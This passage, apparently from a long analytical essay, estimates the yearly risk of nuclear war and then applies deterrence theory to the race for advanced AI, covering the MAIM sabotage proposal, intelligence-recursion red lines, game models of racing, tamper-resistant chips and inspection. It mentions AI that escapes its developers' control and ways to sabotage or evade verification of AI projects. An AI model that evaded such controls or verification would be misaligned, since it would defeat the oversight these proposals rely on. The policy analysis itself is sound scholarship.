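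The third step relies on memory and opinion. Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought they were up to one in a hundred. Hellman discounts Bundy's estimate because American officials did not know that Soviet submarines had nuclear torpedoes or that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to distrust it, but Kennedy did not know these things either. Using Bundy's 1 percent lowers the estimated yearly risk of nuclear use to 0.02 percent, a tenth of Hellman's lowest figure.

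The fourth step may count some of the doubt twice. Kennedy spoke of war, and he told the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, which suggests he had a full-scale nuclear war in mind. If so, his odds already cover the last step, and the range for full-scale war should be 0.2 to 1 percent. Hellman acknowledges this and says he kept the extra step to avoid seeming alarmist.

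He also calls his result a lower bound, because wars can start in places other than Cuba, but that holds only if his other numbers are right. His range for full-scale war is consistent with nearly every view of the distant future, since the chance of avoiding such a war for 1,000 years is 82 percent at his lowest yearly risk and less than 1 percent at his highest.

Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, uses a different method to estimate that the yearly risk before the invasion of Ukraine was about 1 percent, give or take a factor of three. He rules out 10 percent because the chance of getting through 60 years would then have been only one in 400. He rules out 0.1 percent with a thought experiment. If a crisis like the one in 1962 happened about every 60 years, there would be between ten and twenty in a thousand years, and he does not believe humanity would survive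 that many.

The argument against 10 percent is sound, but the argument against 0.1 percent depends on how dangerous each crisis is. If a crisis like that of 1962 happens once every 60 years and has a 6 percent chance of ending in full-scale war, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent. Hellman thinks the chance is above 10 percent, but a 10 percent chance gives a yearly risk of only 0.17 percent. For such crises alone to produce a yearly risk of 1 percent, each would need a 60 percent chance of ending in full-scale war, which is more than Kennedy's most pessimistic guess. Other incidents must add some risk, but Hellman says that none of those he lists from the Cold War came close to 1962.

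He raised his estimate sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, comparing each year of the war to one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a risk of one in six. The first four years of the war passed without nuclear use. If his estimate was right, the chance of that was 48 percent, so the outcome is only weak evidence against it.

Scouras includes Hellman's figure among estimates he considers "of questionable validity", because they differ widely and rest on either intuition or very simple analysis. He adds that even a perfect estimate of the danger in 1962 might not be relevant to later crises. Some of Hellman's inputs show why critics are uneasy. For example, in 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American superior's order that he thought could lead to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman suggests starting with a 50 percent chance that the British general would have obeyed, since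 one of the two officers thought the risk worth taking. A probability based on two generals is closer to a guess than a failure rate that an engineer calculates from thousands of tire failures.

Scouras proposes improving the methods, and he gave Hellman a chapter in the same book in which he criticizes him. Congress also sought better methods, and in the defense authorization act for 2020 it required a study of how to analyze the risks of nuclear war and terrorism. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, carried out the study. Their second report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), describes computing the probability of a scenario from a series of conditional probabilities, as Hellman's chain does. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. For instance, the chance of full-scale war has to be estimated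 for a superpower crisis in which nuclear weapons have already been used, and nobody has ever observed such a crisis.

### What experts and forecasters expect

If the last links in the chain depend on judgment, it makes sense to collect judgments systematically. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report what they describe as the largest such survey, conducted for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent, the median superforecaster 1 percent, and a sample of the American public 10 percent.

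Earlier surveys asked about different events, so the table converts each answer into a constant yearly risk.

| Survey | Event | Chance given | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 29 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 79 security experts, 2005 (the Lugar survey) | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 50 security experts, 2015 | Catastrophic nuclear war within 20 years | 6.8 percent | 0.35 percent |
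| 12 experts on catastrophic risk, 2022 | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8 percent | 0.11 percent |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Williams and colleagues' experts, 2024 | 10 million killed by 2045 | 5 percent | 0.25 percent |
| Williams and colleagues' superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1 percent | 0.05 percent |

The 2015 figure comes from a poll by the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21, 2015). Williams and colleagues assume a shorter period for that poll and get 0.45 percent a year.

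The answers are lower for worse events, as they should be. One terrorist bomb would have counted in 2005, while the 2022 question required about 800 million deaths. But individual answers varied enormously around the medians. Scouras shows that answers to the 2005 survey ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so most of the experts must have been badly wrong. In 2024 two well-informed groups answering the same question still differed by a factor of five. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study that also compares skilled forecasters with experts, uses such disagreement to roughly gauge how uncertain the forecasts are.

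If the yearly risk implied by each 2024 forecast stayed constant, the chance of going 1,000 years without a catastrophe would be about 8 percent based on the experts' forecast, 60 percent based on the superforecasters' and half a percent based on the public's. The respondents did not forecast that far ahead. The superforecasters' better record is a reason to lean toward their lower estimate of the risk, but perhaps not a strong one, because they earned that record mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two, and such a catastrophe has never happened.

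Years without a nuclear attack can refute only the highest estimates of the yearly risk. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the risk of a terrorist nuclear attack on an American or European city at 10 to 20 percent a year. If the risk were 20 percent a year, there would be only about a 1 percent chance of going nineteen years without such an attack, so that estimate looks wrong. At 10 percent a year, the chance would be about 14 percent, which is too high to rule that estimate out.

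Some surveys that appear to measure the risk of an event instead measure how many people expect it. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 percent of 447 foreign policy specialists expect a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years. This figure is not a probability, because if every respondent had thought the chance was 30 percent, presumably none would have said they expected it.

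Williams and colleagues also asked what would change the forecasts. The median expert thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. Easier detection of missile submarines would not change the median respondent's forecast, which is surprising because much of the theory of deterrence depends on submarines staying hidden. Perhaps the respondents thought other weapons would be enough to deter an attack, or did not expect easier detection to matter by 2045.

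The median expert thought that six policies together, including a secure communications network between national leaders and regular reviews of safeguards, would halve the risk. A summary of the article version, the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, notes that respondents saw less benefit in two much-discussed reforms: promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and an end to the American president's sole authority to launch them. Halving the risk the experts estimated would raise the chance of 1,000 years without a catastrophe from about 8 to 28 percent. That is a large gain, but the yearly risks would still sum to infinity. The experts gave each of the two most popular policies only a 15 percent chance of adoption.

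### Histories with nobody left to observe them

All these calculations assume that we could have observed a different record, but nobody would be here to count the years if a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. Observers can only find themselves in a history without an extinction, so on this view the fact that none has happened is weak evidence that the risk was low.

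The size of the effect depends on how many people a war would kill. Let *S* be the chance of 81 quiet years, and let *e* be the average share of observers that a war would remove. An observer picked at random from all the possible histories sees a quiet record with probability

$$\frac{S}{S + (1-S)(1-e)}.$$

If *e* is zero, this probability equals *S*, and the record is 2.1 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as at 1 percent. If wars kill half of all observers on average, the probabilities at those two risks are 96 and 61 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.6. If every war kills everyone, both probabilities are 100 percent, and the record is not evidence for one risk over the other.

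Most nuclear wars would leave many survivors to observe them. A war that killed 10 million people, the threshold in the 2024 survey, would leave more than 99.8 percent of humanity alive. Hellman cites studies in which a war between India and Pakistan could kill up to a billion people by darkening the sky and ruining harvests, which would still leave seven in eight people alive. With *e* at one eighth, the ratio is still about 2. Observation selection therefore has little effect on estimates of the risk that someone will use a nuclear weapon. It matters much more for the risk of human extinction, where *e* is 1 by definition.

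Even in that case, philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of low risk. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that the danger was small.

Near-misses are a useful check because people survive them and can report them. If the risk had been very high and we see no nuclear wars only because of survivorship bias, the surviving histories should still contain many close calls. They do contain some, but Pelopidas and Tertrais, who study the same incidents, disagree about how close those incidents came to nuclear use.

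### Whether deterrence deserves the credit

A low yearly risk would not show that deterrence kept it low. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, argued in 1981 that deterrence did. He reasoned that leaders often misjudge who would win a conventional war, as several did in 1914, but cannot misjudge what a few hydrogen bombs would do to a capital. He was confident enough in this to think that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer.

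The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who popularized the phrase "the long peace" in 1986, considered nuclear weapons an important cause of that peace but not the only one. He also credited the simplicity of a world with two superpowers, how little their economies depended on each other, and the satellites that let each side watch the other's forces.

John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the peace between the great powers. He thought the Second World War had already shown how destructive a war between them would be. Nuclear weapons made the prospect worse, but he compared this to the difference between jumping from a fifth floor and jumping from a fiftieth, since people who enjoy life do neither. He also argued that the victors were mostly content with what they had, and that the Soviet Union preferred supporting revolutions abroad to invading Western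 Europe.

The usual objection is that Europeans also knew in 1939 how terrible a great war was. Mueller answered that almost nobody except Hitler wanted that war, which is fair, but it means that peace depends on there being no second Hitler. An aggressor may hope to win a conventional war with few losses, as Hitler did against France, but that is much harder to hope for against an enemy that can still destroy the aggressor's cities after losing every battle. Nuclear danger also plainly influenced Khrushchev's decision to withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

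The record of India and Pakistan is only weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent full-scale war. War between them was clearly possible, as they had fought in 1947, 1965 and 1971. They have kept their fighting limited since both tested weapons in 1998, but they had also gone 27 years without a full-scale war before the tests.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset analyzed wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and reported in 2018 that the calm since 1945 could still be a chance fluctuation, which would leave less for deterrence to explain. He calculated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change. Europe's great powers had also avoided fighting one another from 1871 to 1914, without nuclear weapons to restrain them.

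Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear weapons, argues that deterrence has failed more often than its defenders admit, because they count crises that ended well as successes and overlook that deterrence did not prevent them. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin although only the United States had the bomb, and in 1950 China attacked American forces in Korea. Wilson's most interesting example is Kennedy, who confronted the Soviet Union in 1962 even though he believed that doing so could lead to nuclear war.

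The deterrence inequality shows how odd that decision was. A leader who accepts a one-in-three chance of disaster must think success is worth at least half the harm the disaster would do. Kennedy can hardly have thought that missiles in Cuba were half as bad as a nuclear war. He may have spoken loosely about the odds, which would weaken Hellman's estimate. Or he may have made the decision before he saw the odds clearly, or thought that doing nothing was also dangerous. Either of these would weaken Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons make leaders see the consequences.

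Defenders of deterrence can correctly reply that nobody in Wilson's cases attacked a nuclear power's homeland or used a nuclear weapon, and the yearly risk is the risk of nuclear use. But these failures of deterrence still help to determine that risk, because every crisis that deterrence fails to prevent is another chance for escalation or accident.

Luck can be combined with any of the other explanations, although it is often listed as a rival to them. If the risk of nuclear use was 1 percent every year, the chance of 81 years without it was about 44 percent. If the risk was 5 percent, the chance was under 2 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the world was nearly always close to nuclear war, but it is compatible with the claim that deterrence worked most of the time and the world was moderately lucky when it did not.

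Waltz's and Mueller's explanations point to different dangers ahead. If Waltz is right, the danger is any technology that makes retaliation uncertain. On Mueller's account, the danger is a leader who finds war attractive, and secure arsenals would help less than Waltz supposes. Historians have trouble separating the two explanations because, for most of the period, retaliation was credible and leaders did not find war attractive.

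### Safe for each generation, unsafe for all of them

In 2007 the political scientist Matthew Rendall argued from this arithmetic that keeping nuclear weapons is a form of exploitation, since the people who will suffer most have no say in it. He granted, for the sake of argument, that the weapons make great wars rarer but far worse. Each generation may then gain by keeping them, because it enjoys the peace and will probably be gone before the disaster. But every generation leaves the danger to the next, and in the end one of them suffers the disaster that the others risked.

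Suppose a world without nuclear weapons has a 2 percent chance each year of a war that kills 60 million people, and a world with them has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a war that kills a billion. Expected deaths are 1.2 million a year without nuclear weapons and 1 million a year with them. Over 30 years, the chance of a great war is 45 percent without the weapons and 3 percent with them, so a generation that counted only its own losses would choose to keep them.

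The comparison changes if the world could recover from the smaller wars, as it did from both world wars, but not from a nuclear one. The chance of a nuclear war over 1,000 years is 63 percent, and such a war would also destroy everything that later generations might have had. Keeping the weapons could therefore make sense for each of the 33 generations in that period considered alone, yet be a terrible choice for all of them together.

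One reply is that abolition has dangers of its own. Schelling warned that in a disarmed world, many countries would stand ready to rebuild their bombs within weeks, and in a crisis each would fear that its rival had already started. Abolition might therefore raise the yearly risk.

A more hopeful reply is that nobody has to rely on deterrence for 1,000 years. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, another half century of it carries about a 5 percent chance of disaster, which might be acceptable if people used the time to build something safer. Rendall's argument suggests they might not, because in 50 years the risk of another half century will look just as acceptable, and the leaders of that time can use the same reasoning.

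## Assured retaliation as a model for the race to build advanced AI

Some strategists would rather extend deterrence to artificial intelligence than replace it. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the most developed proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named to echo MAD. It is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They worry about a race to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

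### How the threat is supposed to work

A country that alone had superintelligence might quickly invent weapons that no other country could match, including some that would make its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, argues that Russia would not be reassured if the United States promised to use the technology only for peaceful purposes. A rival that sees the project nearing success therefore has a strong reason to stop it while it still can. Under MAIM, the rival threatens to sabotage the project, and the builder holds back because it expects to lose what it has built if it continues.

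The saboteur can escalate in steps, starting with spying. Hackers or insiders can then quietly spoil a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. An open cyberattack could shut down a data center's cooling or power, and the last resort is to bomb the building. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are vulnerable to all of this. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax".

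The main line a builder must not cross is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. This might put one country far ahead within months. It might also produce an AI that nobody controls, which would threaten the builder's allies as much as its enemies.

In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments also discuss which steps would bring which kinds of sabotage, allow inspections, and avoid fortifying data centers in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. The arrangement is meant to hold off superintelligence for some years, not centuries, until governments can reach an agreement they can verify.

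### Sabotage before the harm, retaliation after it

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI, especially an intelligence recursion |
| Can the other side see it? | Usually, within minutes | Only partly, and mostly through spying |
| Is the line clear? | Yes, for a large attack | Not yet |
| Does the response work? | Almost certainly, if enough weapons survive | Uncertain, and it may get harder |
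| What does the response cost? | Probably the retaliator's own cities | Very little for a covert hack, possibly a nuclear war for a missile strike |
| When does the response come? | After the harm | Before the harm |

The most important difference is timing. Nuclear retaliation cannot undo the attack that provoked it, so it is hard to explain why the threat is credible. Successful sabotage prevents what the saboteur fears, so a government would still have a good reason to carry out the threat after the builder had ignored it. Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to answer the critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that a victim could tell who had attacked it. A builder that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason to hold back whether or not it could identify the saboteur.

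States are also more likely to carry out a threat when doing so is useful to them. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and governments have repeatedly carried out that kind of sabotage. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

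None of these targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union hinted at doing so in 1969, but neither attacked. This mixed record is a closer precedent for MAIM than the eight decades without nuclear use. It suggests that states carry out preventive attacks, mostly on countries that cannot retaliate strongly, whereas MAIM is supposed to work between the United States, China and Russia.

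### How reliable the sabotage has to be

A builder that gives in to the threat loses its program, and so does a builder that defies it and suffers sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whose objection Hendrycks and Khoja quote, conclude that even a credible threat might not deter it. The deterrence inequality shows how serious this is. Let *G* be the value of winning, *K* the extra loss from defying the threat and failing, and *s* the chance that sabotage succeeds. Going ahead is worth (1 − *s*)*G* − *sK*, so the threat deters only if

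$$s > \frac{G}{G+K}.$$

An attacker facing nuclear retaliation might lose 1,000 times what it could gain, so a 0.1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. If sabotaged, the builder of a superintelligence would lose mainly money and time, while the prize for succeeding might be control of the world. If the prize is worth ten times the loss, sabotage has to work more than 91 percent of the time to deter the builder. If it is worth a hundred times the loss, sabotage has to work more than 99 percent of the time. If the loss, *K*, is zero, as Rehman and colleagues seem to assume, only certain failure would deter the builder.

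Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defiance would bring further escalation, which amounts to raising *K*. But only open war would do enough harm to raise *K* very much, and a government might not want to go to war over a data center. The threat of escalation then has the credibility problem that sabotage was supposed to avoid.

They also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined builder. Protecting a project against sabotage takes resources away from research, and a threat aimed specifically at an intelligence recursion might push the builder toward safer methods. This argument is more convincing, but even if it is right, MAIM would only slow the race or make it somewhat safer.

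### Whether a rival could see the line

Satellites can show how large a data center is and how much heat it gives off, but not what its computers are working on. Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature sabotage. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, warns that a sudden advance could catch governments off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but blame them on the race itself. They are partly right, since rivals would have reasons for sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that has promised to act if a rival crosses a certain line is under more pressure to act on ambiguous evidence.

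The line is also hard to draw. Automation is gradual, and a laboratory whose AI does 80 percent of its research one year might reach 95 percent the next. The laboratory could stay short of "fully autonomous" by keeping a few people to approve the results. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided over whether such red lines would work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a limit on computing power is relatively easy to check, but checking it does not show whether people or AI are directing the research.

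David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support red lines drawn earlier. They also defend keeping the lines somewhat vague, noting that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since it is unclear whether any rival wanted to.

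Hendrycks and Khoja overlook a drawback of vagueness. A threat deters only if the target expects to be safer by complying, and a builder that stopped short of a vague threshold could not be sure that its rivals would leave it alone. They themselves point out that intelligence agencies prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when little is at stake.

Nuclear inspectors had better tools than inspectors of AI systems have today. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Inspectors do not yet have an instrument that can show whether an AI system will do something harmful. Researchers can partly work out what goes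 on inside such systems, but not conclusively enough to satisfy all experts.

Even if MAIM worked at first, it might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that algorithms and chips would keep improving while MAIM held back the largest projects, until a developer could pass today's frontier without a giant data center that rivals could attack. AI might also make the remaining data centers much harder to hack. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government that suspected a hidden project might fire them at the wrong building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could still buy time for safety research, but they cannot say whether it or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

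### The suicide region

Tan argues that the nuclear model breaks down even before anyone gets as far as sabotage. His model has two countries racing to build *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which can do any cognitive task at least as well as people. The leader, the first to deploy it, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is *aligned*, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and the leader gains a prize *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. The expected payoffs are

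$$\text{Leader} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{Follower} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

The size of the disaster makes no difference to this threshold. But deploying AGI is better than a world in which nobody does so only when

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

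Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because countries in it deploy AGI even though they expect a loss. If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000, π is 90 percent and the follower gets nothing, leading beats following once the prize exceeds about 11, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 122. A nuclear first strike with the same numbers also breaks even at 122, since a country that refrains from attacking can expect peace. With a prize of 50, the AGI leader expects to lose 65 and the follower 100, so each country would rather lead.

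If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the lower threshold would stay at 11 and the upper one would rise to about 1,120. Tan therefore expects neither fear of disaster nor a limited accident to stop the race. Concern for everyone's safety even gives a country a reason to hurry if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its AI has a 90 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 80 percent, it expects to lose 200 by following.

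All this assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy. If both wait, neither loses anything. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys. In the example, the expected loss is then 100*q* from waiting and 65 from deploying, so a country should deploy only if *q* is above 65 percent. This threshold is Ellsberg's critical risk again, but it now depends on the size of the disaster. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the expected loss is 965 from deploying and 1,000 from following the rival, which raises the critical risk to 96.5 percent. A larger shared danger therefore encourages restraint, unless each side is nearly certain that the other will deploy.

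Tan acknowledges a similar result, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable if the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his starts with the rival already accelerating. The assumption that the rival is already accelerating, more than the cancellation, makes disaster look irrelevant in his model.

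### How much the winner would win

Tan also assumes that the leader would dominate the follower completely, leaving it no means of retaliation, but his payoffs omit most of the harm to the follower. A follower that faces an aligned AGI gets zero, the same as if nobody had built one, even though Tan writes that it would lose its sovereignty. If domination meant a loss of 200, the total loss from following would be 280, and the critical risk would fall from 65 to 23 percent. Whether the leader could dominate the follower therefore matters even more than his formulas imply.

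Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it could. They suggest that each advance in AI may be too small to give control over a rival one step behind. If AI progressed through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A lagging country could stay close by stealing the leader's model or training its own on the leader's outputs. They wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally believed to be at level two or three of a five-level security scale, on which a company at level five can stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. Military power also requires factories and large numbers of weapons, which software alone does not supply.

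One objection is that an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. They answer that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have won. They admit that none of this is conclusive. Escaping retaliation from a nuclear power would still be very hard, though, because the leader would have to disable nearly every submarine and missile, or reliably shoot down the missiles that were left.

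They conclude that racing is not in a country's own interest, and illustrate the argument with payoffs meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Payoff to a country that | if its rival holds back | if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| holds back | 3 | 0 |
| races, in the view they oppose | 4 | 2 |
| races, in their own view | 3 | 1 |

In the view they oppose, racing has a higher payoff than holding back whatever the rival does. They lower the payoff when both race because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone because it is doubtful that this would bring dominance. They then say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing has the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back and a higher one if the rival races, so any chance that the rival will race favors racing. If the payoff for racing alone were 2.5 instead of 3, a country would do better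 to hold back as long as it put the chance of its rival racing below one third.

Their case therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a country's rival less likely to race. In mid-2025 they saw no AGI race under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. Tan starts from the view that a race is under way, and much of the disagreement is about what each side expects of the other.

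Other changes to the payoffs could also help. Tan proposes an agreement to share the prize, though in the example above the follower would need about 48 percent of it to eliminate the suicide region. He would also require developers to deposit money, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without independent safety certification. This penalty does not cancel out, because only the leader pays it. The ideal deposit is twice *D*, which he admits nobody could pay if *D* represents the ruin of the world.

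Sabotage would have a different effect. Suppose it had a 90 percent chance of stopping any deployment, and the builder bore its own costs even when sabotage succeeded. The prize needed to make leading better than following would rise from 11 to 111, so a country that expected a prize of 50 would no longer race. The prize needed to make deployment worthwhile in itself would also rise, from 122 to 222, so the suicide region would shift to larger prizes without shrinking. MAIM could therefore restrain countries in Tan's model, but larger prizes would require more reliable sabotage. For a prize of 1,000, it would have to succeed about 99 percent of the time.

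### Assurances that a rival can check

A builder of advanced AI could try to remove the motive for sabotage by proving that its AI will not be used to disarm anyone. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a small second processor to AI chips, in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could certify what the chip had computed without revealing everything, and could block forbidden computations.

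Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that such chips might support. One, a *balance of power guarantee*, keeps any country from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the computing power used in training or by requiring the leader to share its models. It could also let each bloc switch off much of the other's AI hardware. They compare this veto to a less violent version of MAIM, since a worried government would not have to bomb anything.

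A *sovereignty guarantee* lets the leader keep its lead but forbids it from threatening other countries' independence, especially by developing technology that would undermine their nuclear deterrents. The 1972 treaty on missile defense placed a similar limit on one known technology. Extending the limit to unknown technologies would require monitoring a country's entire research effort, which Aarne and Petrie think might become possible if AI systems on these chips did most of the research.

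The leading country would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee. A lagging country has reason to refuse one, because it might be too weak to object by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. It would do better to demand a balance of power guarantee early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make believable promises about its use of powerful AI. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification for a model's behavior. But current training methods sometimes fail to produce the specified behavior, and nobody has solved the technical problems of proving compliance to another country. The ability to make such commitments might also help adversaries coerce the United States, because it could no longer refuse a demand by saying that no promise would be believed.

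The chips would need protection too. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand thoroughly. If a government had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them, and with 5,000 the chance would be over 99 percent. A thief who wanted to copy a powerful model out of the system might need only one tampered device, and inspectors would have a 0.1 percent chance of testing it. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing a large secret project than a single theft, so other safeguards would have to prevent theft.

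A flaw in the shared design would be even more dangerous. If changes to the rules needed every country's consent, a government that found the flaw could block the fix and become the only one not bound by the rules. Other governments might act against it on suspicion alone.

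## Which conditions carry over to threats between future civilizations

Tamper-resistant chips and inspections could reassure only governments that can reach each other's data centers. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a much more distant future, in which groups might hold whole galaxies and rely on AI systems far more capable than people. Nobody has seen such a group make a threat, so any claim about how one would behave is speculation, although some of the reasoning comes from the study of ordinary wars.

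The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing astronomical amounts of suffering, has published a research agenda on conflicts of this kind. The group thinks threats by powerful AI agents, or by people backed by AI, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering, particularly threats against altruistic values like Bob's. Its main historical example is the Cold War. Neither superpower carried out its nuclear threats, so the example is alarming mainly if the conditions that restrained them would be missing in a future conflict.

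### Why well-informed rivals might never fight

Two rivals who knew how a fight would end could agree on that result beforehand and keep whatever the fight would have destroyed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with a simple model in which two states can either agree on how to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight a war, with an even chance of winning all of it. War is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

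More generally, suppose the first side would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cause losses of *c*ₐ to the first side and *c*ᵦ to the second, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides prefer peace if the first side's share lies between *p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ. That range is as wide as the sum of the two losses, so it exists whenever fighting causes any loss.

Much the same holds for threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice can spend $500 to destroy $10,000 of Bob's money. Doing so would leave them $10,500 poorer in total, and both would have preferred any payment from Bob of less than $10,000. If each knows exactly what the other will do, Alice either gets her money or sees that she won't and makes no threat, so she never has to carry one out. The argument suggests that executed threats should be rare, but it doesn't rule out extortion,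 since Bob may still have to pay.

Wars happen anyway, and Fearon gives two main reasons. The first is that rivals may disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, war is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They can't simply settle this by talking, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and the other side knows it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan's leaders could not change that by praising their troops, and revealing their war plans might have made winning harder.

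Rivals may also fight, even if they agree about everything, because one of them is growing stronger. Suppose a region produces 1 unit a year forever, and both sides value each year's output 10 percent less than the previous year's, so that the region is worth 10 units today. The declining side has a 70 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 percent chance from next year on, and each side loses 1 unit by fighting. For the declining side, fighting now is worth 6 units and waiting is worth at most 1.9. If it waits, its rival can give it at most this year's whole output, which is 1 unit. From next year on, the rival need only offer what the declining side could then expect from fighting, which is worth 0.9 units today.

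Both sides would do better with a permanent deal. A 65 percent share would be worth 6.5 units to the declining side, and the rival would keep 3.5 instead of the 2 it could expect from a war. But nothing would hold the rival to this promise once it was stronger. Civilizations that keep redesigning their own AI might overtake one another very quickly, which would make the problem worse. The iron-clad contracts that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for would solve it.

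Rivals may be able to settle a dispute peacefully even when they can't divide the prize. In an example from the research agenda, two countries want the same territory and trust the same war simulator. They can avoid war by awarding the territory according to one run of the simulator. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the difficulty is getting the loser to respect the result.

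Powell, who also built the models of brinkmanship, doubts that better information always brings peace. In 1938 the British government was unsure what Hitler wanted, so it made concessions. By late August 1939 it had learned that he wanted more than it would accept, so it decided to fight.

He also notes that a state may prefer war if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to get rid of it. This matters for threats meant to last centuries. Suppose deterrence takes 2 percent of a civilization's yearly output. If the civilization discounts the future by 1 percent a year, the total discounted cost is about two years' output, so a war that would cost three years' output and was certain to remove the rival would not be worth fighting. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the total rises to 20 years' output and the same war would be worth fighting, so patience, which usually helps cooperation,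 can here make war more attractive.

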